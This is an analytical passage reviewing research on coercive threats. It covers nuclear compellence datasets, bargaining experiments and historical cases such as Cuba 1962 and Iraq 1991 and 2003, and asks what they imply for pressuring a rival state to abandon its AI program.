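Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states take on harder disputes. They treated demands about territory or leadership as high-stakes and all others as lower-stakes. High-stakes demands made up 51 percent of nuclear states' demands and 72 percent of other states' demands, so by this measure nuclear states had the easier task. They also cite cases such as the American hostages in Tehran, whom Iran could have released in 1979 with little harm to its security.

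This measure of stakes is crude, however. In Sechser's data, demands to cut import tariffs and demands to admit weapons inspectors both count as policy demands. A demand that a rival dismantle its AI program would presumably fall in the same category, and so count as lower-stakes even if the rival's leaders thought complying would end their rule.

The data also record whether the target complied at the time, but include little information about how long it kept complying. Iraq readmitted weapons inspectors in 1997 after an American threat, and Sechser and Fuhrmann count this as a success. In 1998 the United States and Britain had to make the same demand again, and Iraq refused. A coercer that wants a rival to limit its AI program needs compliance to last for years, so even the modest success rates in these data may overstate its chances.

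### Crises between nuclear powers

Kroenig studied 52 pairings from 20 crises between 1950 and 2001 in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win, even after he adjusted for conventional strength and for which states get into nuclear crises. He also found some support for the claim that stakes matter. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book, he estimates that states with nuclear superiority are over ten times more likely than inferior states to achieve their basic goals.

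Sechser and Fuhrmann replied to the 2013 article with a tally of the same 20 crises. According to the project that compiled the data, the superior side won 10, the inferior side won two (the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961 and the war in Angola in 1975), and nobody won the other eight. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared the superior side's 10 wins in 20 crises to a coin flip, but the comparison is misleading because only 12 of the crises had a winner.

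Twelve crises is still a very small sample. The United States was among the winners in seven of the ten victories by the side with nuclear superiority, so it is hard to separate the effect of its warheads from its other advantages. The 52 pairings also provide less information than 52 independent cases would, because each pair of states appears twice, once from each side, and one side's win is usually the other's loss. Higgins et al. raise this problem in *Survivability Not Superiority*, which reanalyzes Kroenig's data.

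An earlier study by Beardsley and Victor Asal (2009) considered whether states had nuclear weapons, not how many they had. It covered 79 pairings in 36 crises with at least one nuclear-armed state. According to Downes and Glaser's *Compelling with the Bomb*, the study found that a state was more likely to prevail if it had nuclear weapons and its opponent had none, but that this advantage shrank or disappeared when both had them. These results are closer to the skeptics' view than to Kroenig's on rivalries between nuclear powers, but they contradict the skeptics on targets without nuclear weapons.

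### Winning a crisis without coercing anyone

These results conflict partly because of which events the data include. Kroenig, like Beardsley and Asal, used the International Crisis Behavior data, which list crises whether or not anyone made a demand. *Standoffs* cites an analysis that found no coercive threat in about 85 percent of the entries. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers flew into the Congo on American aircraft to rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The data record an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had demanded nothing of the Soviet Union.

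Other victories were successes for deterrence. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, the United States sent ships to protect Taiwan, and China did not attack. Sechser and Fuhrmann doubt that American nuclear superiority contributed to this outcome. Even if it did, the case would not show that superiority can make a state give something up.

The two kinds of data also differ in how they count brute force. Many studies of crises count the expulsion of Iraq from Kuwait in 1991 as an American victory, although the threat that preceded it had failed. A state that could destroy its rival's AI program might do well by the measure used in those studies without persuading the rival to stop.

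Kroenig (2013), in a post for the blog The Duck of Minerva, argued that something must be wrong with Sechser's data. In the main published analysis, only a show of force predicted success, while nuclear weapons, conventional strength and stakes did not. Some of the additional analyses even made weakness look like an advantage, which Kroenig took as evidence that the data are biased in favor of weak states. The pattern does need explaining, but it could arise from what states choose to demand rather than from an error in the data.

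### Who coerced whom over Cuba

Both datasets count the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 as an American success, but President Kennedy also made concessions. He secretly offered to remove the American missiles in Turkey and publicly promised not to invade Cuba.

Beardsley's review points out that an account of the Cuban Missile Crisis could begin before the Soviet missiles arrived. The Soviet Union then becomes the coercer. By putting missiles in Cuba, it got American missiles out of Turkey and obtained a promise that protected Fidel Castro's government. The analyst's choice of starting date therefore determines whether the United States counts as a successful coercer or as the target.

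It is also hard to tell which American threat worked. On the night of October 24, American nuclear forces moved to DEFCON 2, their second-highest level of alert. By the next morning, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had concluded he could not keep the missiles in Cuba without a war. In Downes and Glaser's account, news of the alert had not reached Moscow by then. Khrushchev feared the Americans were about to invade Cuba and expected the fighting to become nuclear.

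The alert seems to have affected Khrushchev's terms. When he heard of it, he sent a letter that asked only for a promise not to invade Cuba. When no attack came, he sent a second letter that also asked for the removal of the missiles in Turkey.

*Threading the Needle* (2025) observes that nuclear powers have often used conventional threats in nuclear crises. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, American conventional strength made an invasion believable, but both leaders feared that it would lead to nuclear war. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether the larger nuclear arsenal mattered. Kennedy also had large interests at stake, so the outcome fits the view that resolve decides crises as well as the view that nuclear superiority does.

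*Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (2019) argues that analysts often settle such ambiguities in favor of the theory they already hold. A few doubtful judgments can change the result when the dataset has only 20 crises, though they would matter little among thousands of events.

### Strong states ask for more

Beardsley also criticizes Sechser and Fuhrmann for neglecting the size of demands. Sechser's bargaining model has already shown why a stronger state may demand more, but the success rate does not reflect how much a state demands.

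Suppose two coercers each want as many of a neighbor's 100 villages as possible. A war would give the weak coercer 10 villages and the strong coercer 70. The neighbor would also suffer losses in the war worth either 5 villages or 15, with equal probability, and the coercers don't know which. It will accept any demand that leaves it no worse off than fighting would.

The weak coercer can therefore get 15 villages for certain or demand 25 with an even chance of refusal. The strong coercer can get 75 for certain or demand 85 with the same risk. If war would do damage worth 10 villages to the weak coercer and only 2 to the strong one, the weak coercer does better with the smaller demand and the strong coercer with the larger one.

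| | Weak coercer | Strong coercer |
|---|---|---|
| Villages demanded | 15 | 85 |
| Chance that the target agrees | 100% | 50% |
| Result if the target agrees | 15 | 85 |
| Result if the target refuses, after the cost of war | Does not arise | 68 |
| Average result | 15 | 76.5 |

A list of threats that records only success or failure shows the weak coercer succeeding every time and the strong one failing half the time, even though the strong coercer ends up with about five times as much.

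This would explain why weakness could look like an advantage in Sechser's data without any mistake in the coding. But it also undermines the conclusion Sechser and Fuhrmann draw from the same data. Equal success rates do not show that nuclear weapons are useless for coercion if the states that have them use them to demand more. To settle the matter, researchers would need to measure how much each coercer demanded and what it finally got, but no existing scale can compare a province with a change of government.

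Kroenig's data have the same problem, because whether a state achieves its basic goals depends partly on how ambitious those goals were. The superior side might have lost some of the crises it won if it had asked for more.

### Concessions that never become crises

Targets also choose which disputes to enter. A strong coercer might have 100 disputes. In 80 of them, the target gives way quietly before the coercer makes a threat. In the other 20, the target cares a great deal, and only 4 targets give in to an explicit threat. The recorded success rate is 20 percent of the 20 threats, although the coercer got its way in 84 of the 100 disputes.

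A weaker coercer might get quiet concessions in 10 of 100 disputes and make explicit threats in the other 90, succeeding in 27. Its recorded success rate, which counts only the explicit threats, is 30 percent, but it got its way in 37 of the 100 disputes. The recorded rates in this invented example are roughly the same as those Sechser and Fuhrmann found, even though the stronger state gets its way far more often.

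Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for how states choose whom to threaten, using a model that estimates both whether a state will make a threat and whether the threat will work. Nuclear states' threats still succeeded no more often than those of other states. However, such a model can adjust only for the causes of threats that it measures, and it does not measure a target's private resolve. Selection could also bias the results in the opposite direction, because if coercers avoid threatening targets that they expect to refuse, the recorded threats will succeed more often than threats in general would.

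James Fearon argued in the 1990s that states consider each other's power and interests before they enter a crisis. States that enter anyway have already taken these into account, so the same facts should not predict which side will back down later. The outcome then depends on what each side learns about the other during the crisis.

In "The Disadvantage of Nuclear Superiority" (2023), as Downes and Glaser describe it, Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin argue that a state with a small arsenal will confront a much stronger one only if it cares intensely about the issue, while the stronger state can enter crises over smaller matters. The threats of the state with fewer weapons may therefore be more believable.

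Fanlo and Sukin tested this on the data Kroenig had used to conclude that nuclear superiority helps in crises. Downes and Glaser accept their starting point but not the assumption that states with larger arsenals have less at stake. The Soviet missiles in Cuba, for instance, mattered a great deal to the United States, which had the larger arsenal.

### Explicit and implied nuclear threats

Most of the crises and threats described so far involved no threat to use nuclear weapons. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026) covers only cases in which a state demanded a change and threatened to use a nuclear weapon if it didn't get it. The state could make the threat in words or through actions such as putting bombers on alert.

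*Compelling with the Bomb*, the 2024 working paper that preceded the article, finds ten such threats in nine cases since 1945. By the same definition, only 6 of 50 pairings (12 percent) with a nuclear-armed coercer in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data contain a nuclear threat. The share is 17 percent in Kroenig's data and 6 percent in Beardsley and Asal's.

| Year | Coercer and target | Demand | Could the target foresee a nuclear threat? | Success? |
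|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender unconditionally | No | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Withdraw from the Suez Canal region | No | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Withdraw from West Berlin | Yes | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Withdraw from West Berlin | Yes | No |
| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Partly | Yes |
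| 1969 (June) | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Yes | No |
| 1969 (August) | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Yes | Yes |
| 1969 (October) | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Yes | No |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | No | No |
| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | End support for cross-border terrorism and hand over suspects | Yes | No |

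The 30 percent success rate is based on only ten cases, so judging one differently would change it by ten percentage points. Sechser and Fuhrmann count the Soviet threat over Suez as a success because Britain and France withdrew. Downes and Glaser count it as a failure because the two countries seem to have thought the threat was a bluff and yielded to American economic pressure. The two pairs also disagree about China in 1969, which agreed to talk but then conceded little. Even when Downes and Glaser count a threat as successful, the target may have had other reasons to comply.

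Downes and Glaser focus less on the rate than on how each threat arose. In what they call selection cases, the target knows that a nuclear threat is possible and enters or continues the dispute anyway. Targets that care little or are too weak tend to drop out beforehand. The remaining opponents are fairly evenly matched in interests and capabilities combined, and the nuclear balance no longer predicts the outcome. The coercer can still succeed if it shows during the crisis that it cares more than the target had thought.

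In surprise cases, the target did not expect a nuclear threat when it entered the dispute. It might not have known that the coercer had nuclear weapons, as with Japan in 1945, or it might have thought them irrelevant. Once threatened, it must weigh them for the first time, so a large nuclear advantage for the coercer should make the target more likely to give way. Downes and Glaser treat the Cuban missile crisis as partly a surprise case because Khrushchev had expected to install his missiles before the Americans noticed, and so gave little weight to the nuclear balance when he decided to send them.

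The failures fit this account fairly well. Over Berlin, the Soviet Union tested dozens of nuclear weapons, but Khrushchev kept extending his deadlines and retreating from his demands, so American officials doubted that he would act. In October 1969, President Nixon ordered a nuclear alert to get the Soviet Union to press North Vietnam to negotiate, but nobody had clearly connected the alert to that demand, and Soviet leaders could not tell what it was for. The 1973 threat surprised Egypt, but it was a vague warning about a superpower clash on Egyptian soil, many steps short of nuclear war.

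With so few cases, though, a good fit is weak evidence. Downes and Glaser sorted the threats into types knowing how each had ended, and the most important success they count in a confrontation between superpowers belongs partly to both types. They acknowledge that only one case followed the full path of repeated escalation that their selection argument describes. They also have to assume that no target made a large concession merely because it expected a nuclear threat, which they justify by saying that such a concession would be easy to see and they know of none.

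The distinction could matter for AI. A rival that has watched another state's lead grow for years and kept its own program going has already taken that lead into account. A sudden demonstration of something the rival didn't know was possible might have more effect, for the same reason that a surprise nuclear threat might.

### Threats that cost little

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's argument that "cheap" threats reveal little resolve offers another explanation for the poor record of strong states. Sechser and Fuhrmann list US failures to coerce much weaker opponents in Panama in 1989, Iraq in 1990–91 and 2003, Serbia in 1999, and Afghanistan in 1998 and 2001. They list only two successes from the same period, against Haiti in 1994 and, briefly, Iraq in 1997. Pfundstein Chamberlain's argument also fits Sechser's finding that threats with a show of force succeed four times as often as those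 without.

But Sechser's variable only records whether a show of force took place. It doesn't distinguish a few ships on maneuvers from an expensive mobilization, which is the comparison that would test the argument. Even an expensive signal can fail. India moved 800,000 troops to the Pakistani border after the attack on its parliament in December 2001 and left them there for months. Pakistan made superficial concessions and soon went back on them.

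The American failures also have other explanations. Complying with several of the demands would have meant losing power or a valued ally, and the targets' leaders may have resisted for that reason. If the cheap-threats argument is right, however, AI that made attacks cheaper and safer for the coercer would not necessarily make the coercer's threats more persuasive. The target would have more reason to expect an attack, but less reason to think the coercer would persist if the attack failed.

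### What the numbers can support

The statistical studies cannot establish that resolve matters more than capability, although writers sometimes interpret the skeptics' results that way. One reason is that none of the studies measures resolve directly. Sechser and Fuhrmann use a show of force as their variable for resolve, but a show of force also requires some capability, and they measure stakes by the broad type of issue. Kroenig finds some support for the importance of stakes but also a strong effect of superiority, which in his theory works by increasing resolve. When the stronger side loses, the reason could equally be the other side's greater resolve or a larger demand.

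The data give good reason to doubt that a state can count on its superiority to make others comply. Nuclear states' explicit threats have failed about four times in five by the strict measure, even though many of their targets were far weaker. Because of selection effects, that figure cannot be used to estimate how much power helps. Selection effects also weaken Kroenig's result, because the superior side may have won crises it chose because they looked winnable.

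The evidence is thinnest for the kind of dispute that AI might cause. One major power threatened another in only 20 of Sechser's 242 pairings, and some of those were joint threats. The closest Cold War examples are two successful American demands, that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba in 1962 and that it stop building a submarine base there in 1970. But the Soviet Union could give up a position in Cuba and keep its missiles and submarines at home, while a state that dismantled its AI program would have no comparable capability left.

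## Experiments on resolve and on promises that may be broken

An experimenter can change one feature of a dispute at random and hold the rest fixed, which removes the selection effects that complicate the statistical studies. But students and survey respondents stand in for governments, and small sums of money or imagined crises for war.

### How people judge resolve

Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, studied how people judge a state's resolve. They used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers describe each case by a list of features and vary them all randomly and independently, so they can estimate the effect of each one separately.

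When judging whether a state would stand firm, ordinary citizens relied heavily on its capabilities, its stakes, the signals it sent and its past actions. So although theorists separate resolve from capability, observers treat a state's strength as evidence of its resolve. This is roughly what one would expect from Kroenig's theory, but the finding is about how people see a dispute and is not evidence of who wins.

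An experiment of this kind also can't show whether stakes or capability matters more in general, because the weight of each feature depends on how much the described states differ on it. If one state's army is ten times the size of the other's and their interests differ only slightly, capability will seem to matter more. If the armies are similar and the dispute is over one side's capital city, stakes will probably seem to matter more.

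More surprisingly, the participants thought democracies less resolved than autocracies, contrary to an influential theory that democracies' threats are especially believable because voters punish leaders who back down. A group of elite decision makers in a follow-up study also thought democracies less resolved, and they read costly signals much as the public did. If Chinese leaders think the same way, the United States would enter a confrontation over AI at a disadvantage unrelated to its technology.

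A signal of resolve can also strengthen the other side's resolve. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang used survey experiments to test for provocation, where a hostile act makes its target more determined to resist. They found strong evidence that it happens, and weaker evidence that honor, vengeance and concern for reputation explain it. A limited strike on a data center might therefore convince the rival that the leader is serious but also make the rival less willing to give way.

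### A game with a shift in power

Other experiments test whether people refuse bargains they expect the other side to exploit later. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley had 72 students play a game based on Fearon's model of the commitment problem.

In each round, one player offers to split a prize worth a dollar. If the second player accepts, each takes a share and the game may go on to another round. If the second player refuses, both pay 20 cents, and a lottery gives one of them the whole prize for that round and all later ones. Both players know that the second player's chance of winning this lottery falls from 70 percent in the first round to 30 percent in all later rounds.

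Half the students played a long version, with a 70 percent chance of another round after each one, and half played a short version, with a 30 percent chance. The table gives the second player's expected earnings.

| | Long version | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of rounds | 3.33 | 1.43 |
| Fight in the first round | $2.13 | $0.80 |
| Fight in the second round, if the game gets that far | $0.80 | $0.23 |
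| Accept the whole first prize, then bargain from weakness | $1.56 | $1.07 |
| Best choice | Refuse every offer | Accept 73 cents or more |

In the long version, fighting at once gives the second player a 70 percent chance of prizes worth $3.33 on average, less the 20-cent cost, or $2.13. By the second round, fighting is worth only 80 cents, so the first player will offer no more than that. Even if the second player gets the entire dollar in the first round, it can expect only that dollar plus a 70 percent chance of another 80 cents, or $1.56. Both players could do better by avoiding the fight, which costs them a total of 40 cents. But the first player would have to promise generous terms in later rounds, and nothing would hold it to that promise.

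Each student played against all eleven others in the session and then went through the whole set again. These are the shares of first-round offers that the students refused:

| Offers | Long version | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 54% | 55% |
| All offers, second time through | 63% | 51% |
| At least 70 cents, first time through | 43% | 24% |
| At least 70 cents, second time through | 61% | 35% |

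The students refused generous offers far more often when they were likely to meet the same opponent again in a weaker position. Across offers of all sizes, the difference appeared only the second time through, and even then it could plausibly have been chance. A longer future encouraged fighting in this experiment, whereas most experiments on repeated play use games in which it encourages cooperation.

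The students still followed the theory only loosely. In the long version they should have refused every offer, but they accepted about four in ten of the generous ones. In the short version they refused about a third of the generous offers. Some of those refusals made sense, because 70 cents is slightly less than the 73 cents they should have held out for.

The design is also limited because every student faced the same shift in power and only the expected length of the game varied. A longer game makes the lottery prize bigger while the cost of fighting stays at 20 cents, and that alone might have tempted some students to gamble. To rule this out, Tingley would have needed a long version with no shift in power.

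Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) comes closer to filling this gap because its laboratory experiments isolate the effect of the commitment problem, which sharply increased conflict. When power was about to shift, whether players also had private information made no significant difference. This fits the theory that better information does not solve a commitment problem.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high fighting costs almost eliminated these preventive wars, as long as the rising player's first offer was large enough. Tingley's game shows why both conditions are needed. If fighting in the long version cost $1.50 instead of 20 cents, the second player should accept any first offer of 84 cents or more, even though accepting would leave that player too weak to get anything afterwards. An offer of 50 cents would still lead to a fight. A war between nuclear powers could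 harm both far more than losing whatever they were disputing, so a generous enough offer might persuade a rival to accept a deal that weakens it. But the prospect of that harm also makes it harder for the rival to believe that the leader would attack if the rival refused.

In these games, the second player can only accept or fight. A state told to give up its AI program can refuse and keep the program while it waits to see whether the coercer acts. Refusal is therefore more attractive to a state than to a student in the experiment, and the results may understate how often governments would refuse.

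### Whether people believe a stronger coercer

Cebul and colleagues tested assurances directly in a March 2018 survey of 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis set in 2025 and advised the president on it. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognize Chinese sovereignty over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. China threatens to harass American forces in the region if the United States refuses, and says it looks forward to peaceful relations once the dispute is over.

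The researchers varied two facts at random. Respondents read that either the United States or China had military superiority in the area and would win a conflict there. They also read that China had made a deal with Vietnam in 2020 to divide another island chain, and had since either kept to it or pressed Vietnam for more.

| | Effect of Chinese military superiority | Effect of having kept the earlier deal |
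|---|---|---|
| Belief that China would carry out its threat (five-point scale) | +0.40 | About 0 |
| Belief that China would leave American forces alone if it got the islands (five-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist the demand (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

As the theory predicts, greater power made China's threat more believable and its assurance less so. The first effect was about twice as large, so a stronger China met less resistance overall. The researchers estimate that having kept one earlier bargain reduced resistance by about 13 percent, at least as much as military superiority did. It did not make the threat less believable.

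All these effects are modest compared with the variation in individual answers. The evidence that power undermines assurances is the weakest. When the researchers strictly corrected for multiple tests, this effect fell just short of the usual standard of significance in the simplest analysis, but met it once they controlled for respondents' characteristics.

Cebul and colleagues conclude from their theory that the United States struggles to coerce others because of its overwhelming strength. Their experiment does not show this, since extra strength helped the coercer. Their explanation is that the typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to act, so the threat had room to become more believable. A coercer whose threats everyone already believes might gain little from more power and lose more trust. This is plausible but untested, because the survey had no version of the crisis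 in which respondents were nearly certain from the start that China would act.

The demand was also mild, since the islands are uninhabited and not American. Conceding them would not leave the United States defenseless against the next demand, whereas a rival might fear that giving up its AI program would.

### Crisis exercises with officials

Exercises can include real officials, and several in 2025 and 2026 dealt with advanced AI. In RAND's Day After AGI series, participants play senior members of the US National Security Council. They receive a scenario, discuss options that their staffs present, and recommend a response to the president. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten of these exercises, whose 119 participants included senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus was accidentally released and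 caused a pandemic.

Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) describes a July 2026 exercise that did involve China. The research institute CSIS put members of Congress and their staff through a simulated Taiwan crisis with AI-backed cyberattacks on American infrastructure. AI was a weapon in that dispute, though, and nobody was trying to make the other side give up its AI program.

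A 2022 simulation in the White House Situation Room seems closer to the subject. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, organized it. According to *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, it mapped possible outcomes of a US-China AI arms race, including trade wars and real wars. The details and results are classified.

Exercises like these can reveal which options officials think of, what information they ask for and where they disagree. They are much less useful for predicting whether a rival would comply. In the RAND format, everyone plays the American side, so the designers decide what the rival does. A second team could play China, but if its members were American experts, its choices would show what American experts believe about Chinese leaders.

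Small samples are also a problem. Participants in one exercise talk to each other and reach a joint recommendation, so 119 people in ten exercises provide closer to ten observations than 119. Suppose a researcher gave five rival teams a threat alone and five the same threat with a detailed assurance, and one team complied in the first group and four in the second. Even if the assurance made no difference and five of the ten teams were going to comply anyway, random assignment would produce a gap at least that large in the assurance's favor about one time in ten.

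### Students, citizens and leaders

Leaders might behave differently from the people in these experiments. Cebul and colleagues cite research finding that elites are more patient than the public and better at reasoning about what an opponent will do next. If so, leaders should worry more than the public about later exploitation, and the experiments would underestimate the problem.

There is a little evidence for this. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances, Supplemental Appendix*, repeated their analysis on the 296 respondents who were over 40 and had a college degree. In this group, China's military superiority no longer significantly reduced resistance, while the effect of its record of keeping the earlier deal was about 50 percent larger than in the full sample. But the first result may only reflect the wider margins of error in a smaller sample,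 and college graduates over 40 are still very different from heads of government.

Tingley instead studied the effect of experience by having students in a game theory class play the long version either before or after a lecture on repeated games. Students who had heard the lecture were 9 percent more likely to refuse first-round offers, but the margin of error ranged from 5 percent less likely to 25 percent more likely.

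The low stakes are a harder problem. A student who chose to fight in Tingley's game risked 20 cents and a share of some one-dollar prizes, then moved on to another opponent. In the survey, the most resolute answer was to stand firm even if more than 100 Americans died, but respondents who chose it faced no consequences. One defense of such experiments is that the theory depends on how the payoffs compare with each other, which a game can copy at any scale. This supports the theory's logic, but it doesn't show how a ruler who expects to lose power or be killed after complying would value the payoffs. Such a ruler might gamble on resistance at almost any odds, or might take any deal that offered a way out, and no experimenter can put a participant in that position.

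## Historical cases in which the demand threatened survival

Some governments have faced demands that threatened their country's survival or their own hold on power. Haun's 2015 book *Coercion, Survival, and War* counts 30 crises between 1950 and 2011 in which the United States threatened or used force against a much weaker state. The United States tried coercion in 23 of them and went straight to brute force in the other seven. Coercion failed in about half of the 23, and about half of those failures ended in war. Threats alone failed more often, in 13 of 19 cases.

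### Haun's rule

Haun counts a crisis as a success if the United States got the core of what it had wanted at the start, which happened in 20 of the 30 crises. He uses the original aims because coercers often lower their demands. In 1968, for example, North Korea seized an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*, and the United States demanded the ship, its crew and an apology. Eleven months later it got back only the crew, after apologizing to North Korea. Haun's test for coercion itself is stricter. He counts coercion as a failure if the United States gave up on it and took what it wanted by force, even if the war went well. This happened in five of the 12 cases since the Cold War: Iraq in 1991, 1998 and 2003, Afghanistan in 2001 and Libya in 2011.

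Threats alone often fail, partly because a strong state sometimes has to use some force to show it is serious, and partly because it often demands too much at first. The target's leader may want a limited attack, since holding out against one shows his domestic rivals that he isn't weak.

Haun's main claim is that demands for homeland territory or a change of government will fail while the target can still fight. The Bosnian Serbs, for example, refused to give up land throughout the war of 1992–95 and finally conceded only what they had already lost in battle. Syria, by contrast, withdrew its ground forces from Jordan in 1970 within days of sending them. It gave up an intervention abroad and kept the air force it needed to defend itself.

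### The larger dataset

Haun's dissertation covers 116 crises between great powers and much weaker states from 1918 to 2003. The great power used compellence in 77 of them and succeeded in 43. Haun's survival rule predicts that compellence will fail if the demand threatens the target state's survival and the target can resist, and succeed otherwise. The rule was correct in 51 of the 77 cases, or 66 percent. Predicting success every time would have been correct in 56 percent.

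The table sorts the 75 cases that Haun lists individually.

| Kind of case | Number of cases | Coercion failed |
|---|---|---|
| Demand threatened the state's survival, and the target could resist | 19 | 13 (68%) |
| Demand threatened the state's survival, but the target could not resist | 9 | 0 |
| Demand did not threaten the state's survival | 47 | 19 (40%) |

Most of the rule's success depends on the judgment that nine targets could not resist. If those nine cases are included, demands that threatened survival failed in 13 of 28 cases (46 percent), only slightly more often than demands that did not.

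Great powers got regime change in nine of the ten cases in which they demanded it, even though it should be the hardest demand to win. Italy had to invade Albania to get it, and the only failure was against North Korea during the Korean War. Haun explains this as a selection effect, in which great powers mostly demand regime change from states that cannot fight back and use brute force against the rest. Regime change was the aim in 13 percent of the compellence cases but 33 percent of the cases that ended in brute force.

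Haun also ran a statistical analysis that adjusted for military strength, sanctions and other factors. Threats to a state's survival were still associated with worse results for the coercer, but the finding met only a loose standard of significance, and fell just short of that when he left out the cases involving Nazi Germany. He found no clear effect from threats to the ruler, which he measured by whether the country had an opposition able to revolt and by the type of regime. The information on opposition groups was patchy, so this doesn't show that rulers ignore the danger, but it leaves individual cases as the main evidence about rulers.

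A demand that a rival close its frontier AI laboratories would not require it to give up territory or change its government, so Haun would probably classify it as a demand for a policy change. It would threaten the rival's survival mainly through what its leaders expected to happen afterwards.

### Testing the fear of further demands

The main rival explanation is that targets resist because they fear further demands. Haun tested it by checking whether the great power had enough forces in place to back up larger demands than the one it was making. If it did, the explanation predicts that the target would resist. This prediction was correct in only 29 of 67 cases, or 43 percent. Haun left out ten cases in which complying would have ended the state, since a state that no longer existed would have no later demands to fear.

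In Haun's statistical analysis, extra forces were associated with success. But those forces also make the present threat more believable, and in the survey experiment by Cebul and colleagues, that effect outweighed the loss of trust. Haun's result is therefore good evidence that fear of further demands doesn't usually decide these crises, but it can't show that the fear is absent. A better test would compare coercers of equal strength that gave different assurances.

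### Iraq in 1991

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, and the United Nations Security Council demanded that it withdraw. To comply, Iraq would have had to give up Kuwait but none of its own territory. Its leader, Saddam Hussein, still refused for six months, despite an embargo that cut imports by 90 percent and exports by 97 percent. In October he told a Soviet envoy, Yevgeny Primakov, that the Iraqi people would not forgive him for withdrawing unconditionally. American and allied aircraft began bombing on January 17, 1991. On February 23, Saddam accepted a Soviet plan for Iraq to leave Kuwait within 21 days.

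President George H. W. Bush had already rejected the plan and set harsher terms. Iraqi troops had to start leaving by noon that day and be out within 48 hours, which would have forced them to abandon many of their heavy weapons. Saddam refused, and the ground war began the next day.

Haun counts the demand to leave Kuwait as a success for coercion and the 48-hour ultimatum as a failure, as his rule predicts. Under the Soviet plan, Saddam could have kept what remained of his army and boasted that he had stood up to the West. A headlong retreat under the ultimatum would have shown his Shia and Kurdish opponents that he was weak. He had reason to be afraid, since both groups rebelled after the war and nearly overthrew him. However, they rebelled after he had been defeated, not after he had made a concession.

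Refusing the ultimatum did not save Saddam's army. Haun estimates that Iraq would have kept at least 1,040 of the tanks it had in the war zone if Saddam had accepted, but only 842 were left after the ground war. Either Saddam misjudged how the fighting would go, or he cared more about not looking weak than about keeping the tanks.

The case fits the rule less neatly than Haun's coding suggests. In late February, Saddam accepted the same demand to leave Kuwait that he had refused in January. By then he had learned how badly his army was placed, and after five weeks of bombing he could give way with less humiliation. The danger a concession poses to a ruler therefore depends on the circumstances as well as on the demand.

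Haun also argues that the ultimatum threatened Iraq itself, because an army without its heavy weapons could not have stopped a later American invasion. But this argument depends on Iraq's fear of what the United States would do next, which is the competing explanation. The United States had just confirmed that fear by asking for more when Iraq was about to concede.

Haun replies that Iraq never publicly cited this fear, even though doing so might have won it assurances. He adds that the United States stopped fighting on February 28 without demanding Iraqi territory or a new government, partly because it had committed itself at the United Nations to limited aims. This restraint is evidence against the rival explanation, but Saddam could not have known about it when he refused. Iraq's public silence is weaker evidence, since a ruler afraid of looking weak has good reason not to announce that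 he expects to be bullied again.

### When the coercer hopes for a refusal

By January 1991 the White House was worried that Saddam would comply. Haun explains that Bush had already borne the diplomatic and political burden of preparing for war, and that a peaceful withdrawal from Kuwait would have left Saddam in power with his best divisions intact. In February the United States brought forward its ground offensive, partly to start it before a settlement could be reached.

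A coercer that has decided to fight may also make a threat while its army is still assembling, simply because it avoids a war if the target gives in and loses almost nothing if the target refuses. A refusal is then weak evidence of whether a sincere offer to stop would have worked. Such threats also give other states a reason to suspect that a demand is only a pretext.

### Iraq in 2002–03

In November 2002, the Security Council demanded that Iraq declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and cooperate with inspectors. Iraq no longer had such programs, but Saddam Hussein had kept this secret to deter his enemies. In December, Iraq declared that it had none, and cooperated with the inspectors. In March 2003, President George W. Bush demanded that Saddam and his sons leave Iraq within 48 hours. Saddam refused, and the United States invaded on March 20.

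Saddam conceded on weapons but would not give up power, which again fits Haun's rule. But the demand for exile is a poor test of that rule. According to Haun, Bush did not promise that Saddam's family would be safe or that his departure would prevent the invasion, so Saddam had little to gain by leaving.

In his dissertation, Haun counts the demand about weapons as a success for coercion and the invasion as a separate use of brute force, while in his book he counts the whole episode as a failure of coercion. Both choices are reasonable, but they show how much a success rate depends on where the researcher draws the line between one crisis and the next.

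Iraq's experience gives other states a reason to doubt that compliance will protect them. Iraq had trouble proving that it no longer had banned weapons, partly because it had deceived inspectors for years. When it removed the last chemical and biological traces from known sites, American officials took this as further evidence of concealment. A state that had hidden part of its AI program could have similar trouble proving that it had stopped.

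*Coercion, Survival, and War* counts Libya's decision in December 2003 to give up its weapons programs as a success for coercion. Muammar Qaddafi, who made that decision, fell in 2011 after the United States and its allies intervened on the side of a rebellion. Coercion did succeed in 2003, but a ruler considering a similar deal today would also take Qaddafi's fall into account.

### States that gave way

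Several states have accepted demands that seemed to threaten their survival. This section also includes China in 1969 for comparison, because it gave way to a frightening threat, but the demand was much smaller.

| Target | Demand | Could it still resist? | What survived compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia, September 1938 | Give Germany the Sudetenland, its western border region | Yes, but without its allies | A smaller state without its main defenses |
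| Czechoslovakia, March 1939 | Accept German occupation | Barely | No independent Czech state |
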